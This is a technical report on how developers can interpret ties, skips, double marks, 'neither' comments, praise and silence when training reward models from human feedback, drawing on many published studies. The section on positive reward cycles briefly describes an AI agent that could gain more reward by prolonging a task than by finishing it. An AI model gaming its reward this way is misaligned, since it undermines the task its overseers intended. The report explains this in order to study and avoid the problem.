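Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The implied reward of an output depends on how much more probable training has made it. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. They treated the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summarisation, they trained a first model on all the human comparisons and treated the pair with the smallest gap in implied reward for each prompt as tied.

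Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations and summaries worse. When the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model replaced Bradley-Terry, performance was about as good as with the ties left out, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point. However, the ordinary DPO runs still assigned each tied pair a winner, which for translation was the version with the marginally higher score. The experiment shows that forcing a winner onto a near-tie is a mistake, but not whether giving each side half a vote would have worked as well as the two tie models.

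It also found a drawback to dropping ties. A translation model trained only on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a probability close to 0 or 1, as if one version were obviously better. When the researchers used the Rao-Kupper formula to sort new pairs, this model recognised 33% of ties and 87% of clear preferences. A model trained on ties with the Rao-Kupper formula recognised more ties (72%) but fewer clear preferences (75%). The researchers had set the threshold so that equal outputs tie half the time, which looks high next to the Arena figures and may explain some of the drop in recognised preferences.

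Liu, Pan and colleagues extended half-votes to finer scales, which they call ordinal feedback. "Better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, and so on down to 0. This coding is sound if the labels, averaged over annotators, equal the share of the population that would prefer A. To achieve this, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the output. That gives the label a definite value, but annotators must then predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

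Their experiment treated a large reward model's preference probabilities as the truth and drew labels from them. For example, if the true probability was 0.8, a three-level label was 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which averages 0.8. They then trained two small reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
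| --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels (no ties) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the tie, and going from three levels to five added less than a point. But these labels met the averaging condition by design. The scheme also produces far more ties than people do, and would label two equal outputs a tie every time.

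In a second experiment, the same researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the share of ties. The Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench was 76.6% with no ties and 76.7% when a quarter of the pairs were tied, but its average penalty against the true probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33. It ranked outputs about as well as before but was much less overconfident. When every pair was tied, accuracy dropped to 44%, because a model can fit every half-vote by giving all outputs the same reward.

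In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) compared dropping ties with counting them as half-votes (a label of 0.5) and found no consistent difference. They trained world models, which predict what will happen next in a simple game, from a program's judgements of which prediction was more accurate. They used two training methods on three games. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, half-votes cut the average error from 0.115 to 0.086 with one method and raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 with the other. Most of the differences were within the margin of error. Half-votes brought no reliable benefit even though the 0.5 label was always correct, since a tie in this study meant that two predictions were exactly equally wrong.

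Liu, Ge and Zhu report a clearer advantage. They had language models label the ties in an existing dataset, and fine-tuning with the Rao-Kupper model beat fine-tuning with Bradley-Terry. They name the lack of human-labelled ties as their main limitation. This evidence gives a developer good reason not to force a winner onto a tie, but only weak reason to prefer one of the other codings. Comparing two of those codings on the developer's own data is more useful than any of these results, and the comparison should measure how confident the model is about near-ties as well as how often it picks the right winner.

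### What a double mark is worth

All of these codings assume that the annotator could record a tie, but the form that produced the double tick in the opening example had no tie option. Suppose the click log shows A first and then B. The invented rates below are how often this mark would occur under each of three readings.

- The annotator sees a tie. Of the people who do, 10% tick both boxes, starting with A.
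- The annotator prefers B, but ticked A first and didn't erase it. This happens to 1% of the people who prefer B.
- The mark is a slip and has nothing to do with the outputs. Such slips make up 0.5% of all responses.

Adding up the three routes gives the probability of the mark for any reward gap:

P(double mark) = 0.10 × P(tie) + 0.01 × P(B preferred) + 0.005

The Rao-Kupper model with α = 0.5 supplies the probabilities of a tie and of a preference for B.

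| True gap | From ties | From corrections to B | From slips | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A leads by 3 | 0.0047 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| A leads by 1 | 0.0195 | 0.0018 | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| Equal | 0.0245 | 0.0038 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| B leads by 1 | 0.0195 | 0.0062 | 0.005 | 0.031 |
| B leads by 3 | 0.0047 | 0.0092 | 0.005 | 0.019 |

The mark is most likely when the outputs are close, and it is only slight evidence that B is better. It is 1.2 times as likely when B leads by 1 as when A leads by 1, compared with 3.4 times for a clear vote for B. To train on the mark, the developer uses the negative logarithm of its total probability as the penalty, as for an ordinary tick.

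The result depends on the rates. If 10% rather than 1% of the people who prefer B left a stray tick in A, the mark would be twice as likely when B is ahead by 1 as when A is ahead by 1. On paper, where nobody can see which tick came first, corrections to A would be as likely as corrections to B, so the mark would not be evidence for either.

These rates also imply that double marks identify only a small share of the annotators who see a tie. When the outputs are equal, 24% of annotators see a tie but only 2.4% tick both boxes. If the rest of those who see a tie tick one box at random, 22% of responses look like ordinary votes but come from people who had no preference.

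A fixed soft label is simpler than the full calculation and can give similar results. An earlier example gave a double mark a target of 0.4 for A. Under that label, a lead of 1 for A is 0.80 times as plausible as equal outputs, and a lead of 1 for B is 0.98 times as plausible. The full calculation gives 0.79 and 0.92. The two methods still roughly agree when either output leads by 3.

The soft label and the full calculation give different results when the model already has strong evidence. If hundreds of other comparisons have put A ahead by 6 and one double mark then arrives, the soft label pulls the gap down with a force of 0.60, close to its maximum. The full calculation pulls with a force of only 0.05, because with a gap that large there is a 95% chance that the mark was a slip.

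The soft label also does not depend on how careless the annotators are. If slips made up 5% of responses instead of 0.5%, a double mark would be weak evidence of anything. In the calculation, a lead of 1 for A would then be 0.91 times as plausible as equality instead of 0.79, but the soft label would still be 0.4. A developer who wants to keep soft labels can get much of the calculation's benefit by giving doubtful marks less weight in training. Both methods need estimates of the rates, which have to come from asking some of the people who made the marks.

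### Skips

A skip is at least a deliberate act, unlike silence while a system trains live, but the annotator gives no reason for it. Its value to the learner depends on why people skip. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built that reason into a simulated annotator, a program that knows the true reward and compares pairs of clips of simulated robots. It applies these rules in order:

1. If both clips score below a skip threshold, skip the pair.
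2. If the scores differ by less than a tie threshold, call the clips equal. The learner receives a half-vote.
3. Otherwise, pick a winner.

With invented thresholds of 10 for skipping and 2 for ties, the program skips a pair of clips that score 4 and 9, marks 15 and 16 as a tie, and picks a winner between 4 and 16. It also skips 4 and 5, which would otherwise be a tie, because it applies the skip rule first.

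The paper calls the skipped clips "incomparable", and the learner discards them. In this report's terms, both clips are bad, and the program could easily have compared them. The paper's discussion of results gives a third description, that the program skips pairs with similar behaviour. This inconsistency is harmless in a simulation, where anyone can read the rule, but in a database of human skips nobody could work out afterwards which description was right.

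The benchmark tested the two rules separately, comparing each with an annotator that always named the true winner. On a difficult task, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, learners did better when the annotator skipped bad pairs, and also when it called close pairs equal. A correct answer can apparently be less useful than no answer, perhaps because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips teaches the model a difference that hardly exists, as it did in the DPO experiments. Comparisons between two failures may also give little information about what success looks like. Real annotators apply their thresholds less consistently than a program does, and some of their skips will come from boredom.

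When human annotators skip a pair, the safest coding is to leave it out of training and count the skips, though discarding pairs can bias the remaining data. The pattern of skips often suggests the reason. The cause is probably the annotator if one person skips eight out of ten items that colleagues judge without trouble, and probably the item if most annotators skip it.

The calculation for double marks also applies to skipped items. Suppose both outputs are bad in 10% of pairs, and that annotators skip 30% of those pairs and 2% of the others. One skip then raises the chance that both outputs are bad from 10% to 63%, and two independent skips raise it to 96%, which is reason enough to generate new outputs for the prompt. A comparison between A and B cannot record that both are bad, so to train on that information a developer has to treat "neither" as an option that the annotator chose over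 both.

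## Inferring intent from the options a person had

To treat "neither" as a choice, a developer needs a model of what else the annotator could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a general one in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat a response as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them, and assume that people tend to choose whatever leads to better behaviour from the system. This suits off-protocol responses because the developer can work out the options after the response arrives.

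### A recipe for unplanned feedback

The recipe has four steps:

1. Name the choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done, including what they did.
2. Define the grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. Only behaviour has a reward, so a button press has none until ψ links it to something the system does.
3. Assume that the person chooses better options more often.
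4. Use Bayes' rule to update the learner's beliefs about the reward.

For the third step, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option stands for several possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best. With two outputs and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The fourth step multiplies this probability by the learner's earlier belief in each reward function:

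P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

The paper's example is an off switch. Suppose a cleaning robot is about to drive over some papers on the floor, and its owner switches it off. The owner could either switch it off or do nothing. Switching it off stands for what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the route it was going to take.

Suppose stopping is worth 0, and driving on is worth −3 if the papers matter and 1 if they are rubbish. With β = 1, the owner presses the switch with probability 0.95 if the papers matter and 0.27 if they are rubbish. If the robot starts with a 50% belief that the papers matter, a press raises that belief to 78%, and it falls to 6% if the owner watches and does nothing.

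Researchers still use this model. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, gives an emergency stop the same two options. But other groundings can lead to different lessons. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) assume that a supervisor becomes more likely to stop a robot as its mistakes add up, with older mistakes counting for less. The stop is then evidence about what the robot had already done, whereas in Jeon and colleagues' version it is evidence about what the robot was about to do. If the owner pressed the switch because the robot had just knocked over a vase, a robot using Jeon and colleagues' version would wrongly attribute the stop to the papers.

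### "Neither" on a form with two boxes

If an annotator leaves both boxes empty and writes "neither", meaning that neither output is good enough, the choice set needs a third option. This option can represent the standard the annotator expected, even though neither output meets it. Economists call this kind of alternative an outside option.

Jeon and colleagues treat punishment in a similar way, although they do not work through a form like this. They cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a system based on how it performed relative to their expectations. Punishment therefore stands for the behaviour the person expected, which the learner may never have seen.

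If s is the reward of the expected standard and β = 1, then

P("neither") = exp(s) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB) + exp(s))

When A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, an annotator writes "neither" with probability 0.67 if their standard is 2, and 0.21 if it is 0.

The next table keeps the standard at 2 and changes the outputs. A leads by 1 in all three rows, so an ordinary comparison model gives A a probability of 0.73 in each.

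| Outputs | Rewards of A and B | Tick A | Tick B | "Neither" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both good | 3 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Both middling | 1 and 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Both bad | −1 and −2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The learner can use a "neither" response to distinguish between these rows, which it could never do with a comparison. If it starts with equal belief in each row, a single "neither" lowers its belief that both outputs are good from 33% to 12% and raises its belief that both are bad to 52%.

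With enough responses, the learner can also estimate how far each output falls short of the standard. The logarithm of the ratio of "neither" responses to ticks for A equals s − rA. In the middle row that is log(0.67/0.24), so A falls short by about 1.

The learner recovers the outputs' quality only relative to the annotator's standard. Good outputs judged against a standard of 2 produce the same responses as middling outputs judged against a standard of 0. A single "neither" is therefore not enough to determine whether the outputs were poor or the annotator was demanding, although that person's responses to other items can help.

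If the annotator meant "neither is better", the natural grounding is a coin toss between A and B, which is worth the average of their rewards. Putting that average into the formula gives Davidson's model of ties with ν = 1, which predicts that outputs with equal rewards tie a third of the time. If it is unclear from the comment which reading is right, the developer can assign a probability to each, as for a double mark.

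Considering only three options is also a simplification, because the annotator could have written anything on the comment line. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that many uses of reward-rational choice are hard to apply directly because the set of options is huge or infinite. The developer therefore has to assume a short list of things the annotator might plausibly have done.

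### Leaving the form as evidence

Jeon and colleagues use the term meta-choice for a person's choice between types of feedback. In their model, the person first picks a type, such as ticking or writing, and then picks a response of that type. The first stage uses the same formula as before, but the value of each type is the average reward of the behaviour the person would end up choosing with it. A separate number, β₀, measures how well people choose between types.

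For the middling pair above, an annotator who ticks a box will choose an output worth 0.73 on average, while writing "neither" stands for a standard worth 2. With β₀ = 1, the annotator writes a comment with probability 0.78. For the good pair, ticking a box is worth 2.73 on average, and the probability of writing falls to 0.32. Leaving the boxes empty to write a comment is therefore 2.4 times as likely when the outputs are middling as when they are good.

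Writing takes effort, which makes it stronger evidence. If the effort is equivalent to losing 1 unit of reward, the two probabilities become 0.57 and 0.15, a ratio of 3.8. Jeon and colleagues suggest adding effort to the model but do not test it.

They tested meta-choice itself with a simulated person supervising a robot on a grid. The robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava, and the person could either correct its route or switch it off. One version of the robot learned only from the feedback it received, while the other also learned from which type of feedback the person had not chosen.

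On one map, every available correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better choice. The robot that took account of this became more confident that lava was bad. On another map, correcting the route was better, and the robot inferred from the unused off switch that reaching the goal mattered. In both cases, the robot that considered the unused option behaved better on new maps, and its advantage grew as β₀ rose.

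At β₀ = 0, the person picks a type of feedback at random. The two robots then did equally well, because the one that modelled meta-choice had the correct β₀ and so ignored the choice. In a further test, the researchers gave the learner the wrong β₀. When the person chose at random but the learner treated the choice as deliberate, its beliefs became very inaccurate and its expected losses were high. When the person chose at least moderately well, an inexact β₀ distorted the learner's beliefs very little. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer not to assume a deliberate choice when people are poor at choosing between types of feedback.

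An annotator may write a comment instead of using the boxes for reasons unrelated to the output. The boxes might not work on their phone, or their last project might have required comments. A developer can check whether the choice varies with the outputs. If someone comments on every item, their choice to comment on a particular one is uninformative, although the comment's content may still be useful.

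### When the learner has the options wrong

The learner sees what the person did but usually has to guess which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

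An error in the learner's choice set is easiest to detect when a person gives a response outside that set. A learner that allows only A and B gives "neither" a probability of zero, so receiving that response shows that the model is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot then fall back on some safe behaviour. The errors they studied are harder to notice because the person's response is in the learner's choice set.

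In their main experiment, a simulated person showed a robot a route across a grid containing lava. The person always picked the best route they had considered, but the robot was wrong about which routes those were. The researchers compared this robot with one that knew the true options. Regret is the reward lost because of the error, so negative regret means the error helped.

| Learner's choice set | Did the person consider the best option? | Average regret |
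| --- | --- | --- |
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, some wrongly added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Some options missing, some wrongly added | No | 2.06 |

Each row is an average over 24 cases. The median regret was zero in every row, because most errors did not shift the robot's beliefs enough to change its route. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with high regret, the highest being 24.7.

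Suppose a person would show the same route whichever of two choice sets they had. If the robot loses by assuming the larger set when the smaller one is true, it gains the same amount by assuming the smaller set when the larger one is true, which is why the first two rows mirror each other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if both arrangements are equally likely, though individual errors still help or hurt.

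Inference goes badly wrong when a person has only bad options but the learner's model of those options includes better ones. Suppose someone considers two routes, both long and both through lava, and shows a robot the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of options contains that route and several shorter, safer ones, but nothing worse. It therefore infers that the person passed over the better routes because they like lava and long journeys, when they actually dislike both.

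Randomly chosen sets don't realistically represent what people overlook, so the researchers also simulated a person with a plausible habit. This person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an ending. The best route avoided lava and never reached the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had considered and rejected this route, which led to a regret of 0.67.

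Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should err towards a large choice set, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. All their evidence comes from small grids and simulated people, and on an annotation form the advice can cause errors of its own. Suppose the learner includes "neither" as an option, but the annotator never thought of writing it. The annotator's tick for A is then no evidence of whether the outputs are good. The learner, using the table above, treats it as evidence that A beat the standard, and raises its probability that both outputs are good from 33% to 66%.

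A developer can avoid most of this by estimating how many annotators considered the extra option. If only 10% did, a tick for A raises the same belief to just 35%. A written "neither" remains equally strong evidence, because anyone who wrote it must have considered that option.

### Annotators who are trying to teach

An annotator may also choose a rating for its effect on the learner. They might tick "A much better" for a small improvement to make sure the model learns it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a person who teaches in this way with a literal person, who acts only on their preferences.

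In one example, a robot watches someone walk to learn whether grass is safe to walk on. It already knows that pavement is safe. If grass is also safe, a literal person is equally likely to take either, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is safe. The robot starts out 50% confident that grass is safe, then sees the person take the pavement. Its confidence falls to 33% if it assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is a teacher.

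Treating a teacher as literal therefore wastes some information, and treating a literal person as a teacher can make the robot certain of something false. Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake never gives a better result than the first. Write U(person, learner) for how well the pair does:

U(teacher, literal learner) ≥ U(literal, literal learner) ≥ U(literal, teacher-assuming learner)

The first step holds because a teacher's behaviour is at least as helpful to a literal learner as a literal person's is. The second holds because the literal learner already makes the best use of a literal person's behaviour, so any other interpretation can do no better. The proof applies to any task in which the person and the learner share a goal, but it depends on the teaching being at least somewhat helpful.

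Milli and Dragan then used an existing experiment with 60 people recruited online. Participants moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points. Some participants scored only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would also receive the learner's points.

The learner that assumed it was being taught did badly with literal participants, as the proof predicts. Surprisingly, the literal learner did slightly better even with participants who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers, who followed the model exactly, the learner that assumed it was being taught did better.

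Real teachers evidently do not behave like the teaching model. When the researchers fitted both models to each participant, the literal model fit better for 89.7% of those asked to act literally, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. Simulating that mixture cut the teacher-assuming learner's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal learner's. At 90%, the teacher-assuming learner would still have been ahead, so the mixture explains only part of the result, and people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

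A more accurate model of people might seem to be the answer, but Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse at working out what the person wants. In their example, there are two possible goals, three possible actions and nine observations. One model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the other does. But when each model works backwards from the actions, the better predictor gives the true goals a probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for its rival. (The paper's printed formula has one factor too many and would give 0.099, but its tables give 0.148.)

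This happens because some prediction errors do not harm inference, and some even improve it. The rival badly underestimates how often people with one of the goals take a certain action, but the action still identifies the goal because only people with that goal ever take it. The rival also overestimates how often the same people take a second action, which people with either goal might take. It therefore treats the second action as evidence for their goal, which was the true goal in two of the three cases where someone took that action. The better predictor treats the second action as equally likely under both goals, so those cases don't help it infer the goal. For annotation, this means that a model can predict well how people fill in forms and still misinterpret what they meant.

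A developer should therefore start with the literal interpretation and assume teaching only for annotators whose records support it.

### Do people really choose this way?

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object to the whole approach because they think the Boltzmann distribution, the formula in step three, treats people as noisy but unbiased. They argue that real feedback is personal, depends on context, and changes over time. For example, a novice and an expert can reliably judge different things, a doctor may be more careful with an AI system than a casual phone user, and anyone can get tired.

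People may also still be working out what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the formula does not model learning, so it adds the assumption that a person's estimate of the reward gets closer to the truth over time. Under that assumption, an annotator's later judgements might deserve more weight than their earlier ones.

Jeon and colleagues defend the formula as a way to avoid unjustified assumptions. Suppose a developer knows only how far people's choices fall short of the best option on average. Many patterns of choice fit that average, and the formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond it. For example, if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, someone who falls short by 0.27 on average must choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to β = 1.

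This is a good defence for a developer who knows nothing else about the annotators, but it weakens as the developer learns more about them. If the records show that an annotator favours whichever output is on the left, the model should include that habit, since changing β will not capture it.

Another reply is to keep the formula but vary β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use an AI judge to estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a particular choice. They then set

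β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the choice starts to lose much of its weight, and k controls how sharply it does so. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. If the reward model currently puts A ahead by 1, a tick for B narrows the gap with a force of 0.69 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases such as the gambler's fallacy. They built the training data so that the biased answer was preferred three times out of four. Language models trained with the varying β preferred the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and did not get worse at unrelated tasks. But the labels were simulated, and the larger experiment needed some human help because its AI judge got the direction wrong for some kinds of bias.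 The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find and reverse those errors.

Lowering β makes the learner ignore a doubtful response, but it cannot recover what the person meant. For the annotator who read the five-point scale backwards, it is better to change the grounding function so that a 2 means a mild preference for B. The learner can then make full use of the response.

Lindner and El-Assady are right about how people behave, but they concede that more realistic models will probably make learning harder. How much their objection matters depends on the kind of errors annotators make. If the errors are random, a learner using the simple formula mostly just needs more data, but if annotators overlook the same option or share the same bias, more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Developers should therefore put most of their effort into the choice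 set and the grounding function, and less into refining the formula.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

Because every kind of feedback is evidence about the same reward, a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. If one annotator ticks A and another writes "neither" about the same pair, the tick is evidence that A is better than B, and the comment is evidence that both fall short. The learner can use both responses without converting them to a common label. Multiplying assumes that the responses are independent once the reward is known, which fails when people can also choose which type of feedback to give (meta-choice).

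Experiments with several types of feedback are still at an early stage. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They trained a separate reward model on each type in ten environments, mostly simulated robots and driving. Other types often matched or beat comparisons. Feedback on groups of situations generally did best, though they note that it would be difficult to collect from real people.

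They then averaged the six reward models. On one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, the average did as well as the best single type of feedback. On another, Walker2d, it did no better than the typical single type, and sometimes worse. Weighting each model by its confidence did not reliably solve the problem. So more types of feedback do not guarantee a better result, at least when the learner combines them only after training.

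Baur and colleagues argue that averaging separate models leaves the developer to reconcile their different scales. Their method learns one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together, with a separate probability formula for each. For example, a rating of 4 means that the behaviour's quality fell between two thresholds on a scale where the thresholds need not be evenly spaced. They report that, in simulated tasks, learning from all four types of feedback together beat learning from any one of them, and the trained systems coped better with changes to their environment.

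Their method accepts any type of feedback that has a probability formula. "Neither" has one, so a developer could train on those responses alongside ordinary ticks without first turning them into ties or votes. The developer would still have to estimate each annotator's standard.

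## Learning how each person gives feedback, including silence

A demanding standard is only one of the habits people bring to feedback. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. As Sophie moved around a kitchen, participants used a mouse to send messages from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). They could also click on an object to show that a message was about it. The researchers called these messages feedback and explained that participants could not tell Sophie what to do.

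Many participants tried to tell Sophie what to do next anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Sophie had not yet done anything with it, so the reward must have meant "use this next". For eight participants, fewer than half of the rewards about objects concerned the last object Sophie had used. The learning algorithm treated every message as feedback on what had just happened, so if Sophie had just put the eggs down in the wrong place, a reward meaning "now the bowl" reinforced the mistake.

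Participants also praised more than they criticised. On average 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the task correctly. Some said they believed the robot would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have stopped criticising because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

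The next version of the game gave guidance its own channel. People could right-click an object, and Sophie then tried to choose an action involving it. A second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006), reports significant improvements on several measures of learning. But a new channel helps only with messages that the designers have foreseen, and it doesn't help with feedback already in the database. To interpret unforeseen messages or existing feedback, the learner needs a model of how the person uses the channel they have.

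### Why praise is not a score to maximise

Training a system to collect as much reward as it can goes wrong when the reward is a person's praise. Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk three steps along a path into the house, and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. The dog gets three biscuits for walking straight in. If it cares only about biscuits, it will never go in, because it can keep stepping forward and back and get a biscuit on every second step for as long as the owner keeps giving them.

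Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. The owner could break it by punishing each step back at least as much as they reward a step forward, but people don't seem to do this. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) had people train virtual dogs to follow a path to a goal. Some dogs used standard reinforcement learning and went back along the path to collect more rewards, which they could keep doing because people kept rewarding the same steps. An AI agent that got a thumbs-up for every sensible step might likewise collect more reward by prolonging a task than by finishing it.

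The learner can instead treat praise as a message. A biscuit then means "that was the right step", and the learner uses Bayes' rule, as in reward-rational choice, to work out which target behaviour best explains the owner's messages. A dog that learns this way concludes that the owner wants it to go forward, and goes into the house.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) ran three sets of experiments to test whether people use rewards and punishments as communication or as reinforcement, and found a strong bias towards communication. In the third set, the bias held even with learners that maximised reward. People also seem to interpret punishment as communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) report in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment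 that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

### Praise depends on what the learner usually does

A trainer, meaning an annotator who responds while the learner acts, can praise an action at one time and criticize the same action later. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog's first two runs matched that description. The bad dog walked straight across the green squares, the alright dog took a safe detour, and the good dog took the shortest safe route. On the third run, every dog took the detour, and workers rated each step from −50 to 50.

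MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

A(action) = Q(action) − V

Q is the learner's expected future reward if it takes the action, and V is its expected future reward if it behaves as usual. Suppose crossing the green is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The table compares the advantage of the detour under these invented values with the workers' average rating of its first step.

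| Dog's earlier behaviour | V | Advantage of the detour | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 2 | 4 | 9.8 |
| Alright | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | 10 | −4 | −10.8 |

The model predicts the first and last rows correctly. In the middle row, the dog only repeats its earlier behaviour, so the advantage is zero, yet workers gave clearly negative ratings. Perhaps they were punishing a lack of progress, which the advantage does not measure.

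The researchers built a learning algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. The stronger the praise, the more likely the last action becomes. Criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If people's signals match the advantage on average, the learner will settle on behaviour that no small change would improve. COACH also allows for reaction time, since people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. On a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, it applied each signal to the robot's action from six decisions earlier.

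MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier method that treats each signal as a sample of the action's true reward. Under that assumption, praising an action can make it less likely. Suppose a trainer's rapid rewards for standing still add up to 8, and those for moving forward add up to 5. The trainer then gives one more reward, worth 1, for standing still. If the learner averages 8 and 1, the value of standing still drops to 4.5, below the 5 for moving forward. The robot starts to move, even though every signal it received for standing still was praise. The researchers produced this kind of unlearning on a real robot. With COACH, any praise for standing still makes it more likely.

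The robot learned all five test behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, and only the three simpler ones with TAMER. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used teaching methods that suit COACH, so it is not known how well COACH would work with ordinary people.

Annotators who rate one output at a time may shift in the same way. Someone who praised a mediocre summary in March might mark down an equally mediocre one in June because the model has improved since. A developer can check for this only if the database records which model versions each annotator had seen.

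### What silence means

COACH learns nothing from silence, although silence can be as informative as explicit feedback. Dog trainers often give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a missing treat implies that the dog made a mistake. Silence from a trainer who only scolds implies that the dog got it right.

A person's feedback strategy is when they tend to praise, criticise or stay silent. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) distinguish four strategies in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. The table gives illustrative rates for each and shows what one silence implies about whether the learner's action was right, if the learner starts out undecided.

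| Strategy | Silent after correct actions | Silent after wrong actions | Chance that the action was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Reward-focused | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Punishment-focused | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Inactive | 90% | 90% | 50% |

For the reward-focused trainer, the last column is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1). The punishment-focused trainer's two rates are reversed, so the same silence makes the action 90% likely to be correct. Only the ratio between the rates matters. If a chat user leaves 98% of good answers and 95% of bad ones unrated, their silence lowers the chance that an answer is bad only from 50% to 49%.

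These figures assume that the trainer never misjudges an action. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), allows for mistakes. It assumes that feedback arises in two steps:

1. The trainer decides whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε.
2. If the action seemed correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it. If it seemed wrong, they stay silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise criticise it.

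There are therefore two routes to silence after any action:

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

With the reward-focused rates and ε = 0.05, these come to 0.14 and 0.86, so after one silence, the action is 86% likely to be wrong instead of 90%.

After each response, SABL multiplies its belief in every possible target by the probability that the target would have produced that response. It then takes the action it considers most likely to be correct. Suppose a dog can run in four directions, one of which is correct. It tries left, right and down, and the reward-focused trainer says nothing each time. These three silences raise the dog's belief in "up" from 25% to 67%. If it then runs up and gets praise, the belief rises to 97%.

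In this model, the trainer is always watching. If the trainer instead looks away at random half the time, silence follows 55% of correct actions and 95% of wrong ones (again ignoring misjudgements), and an action met with one silence is only 63% likely to be wrong. Loftin and colleagues note that, in live training, it is not always clear whether a person is teaching or just looking on.

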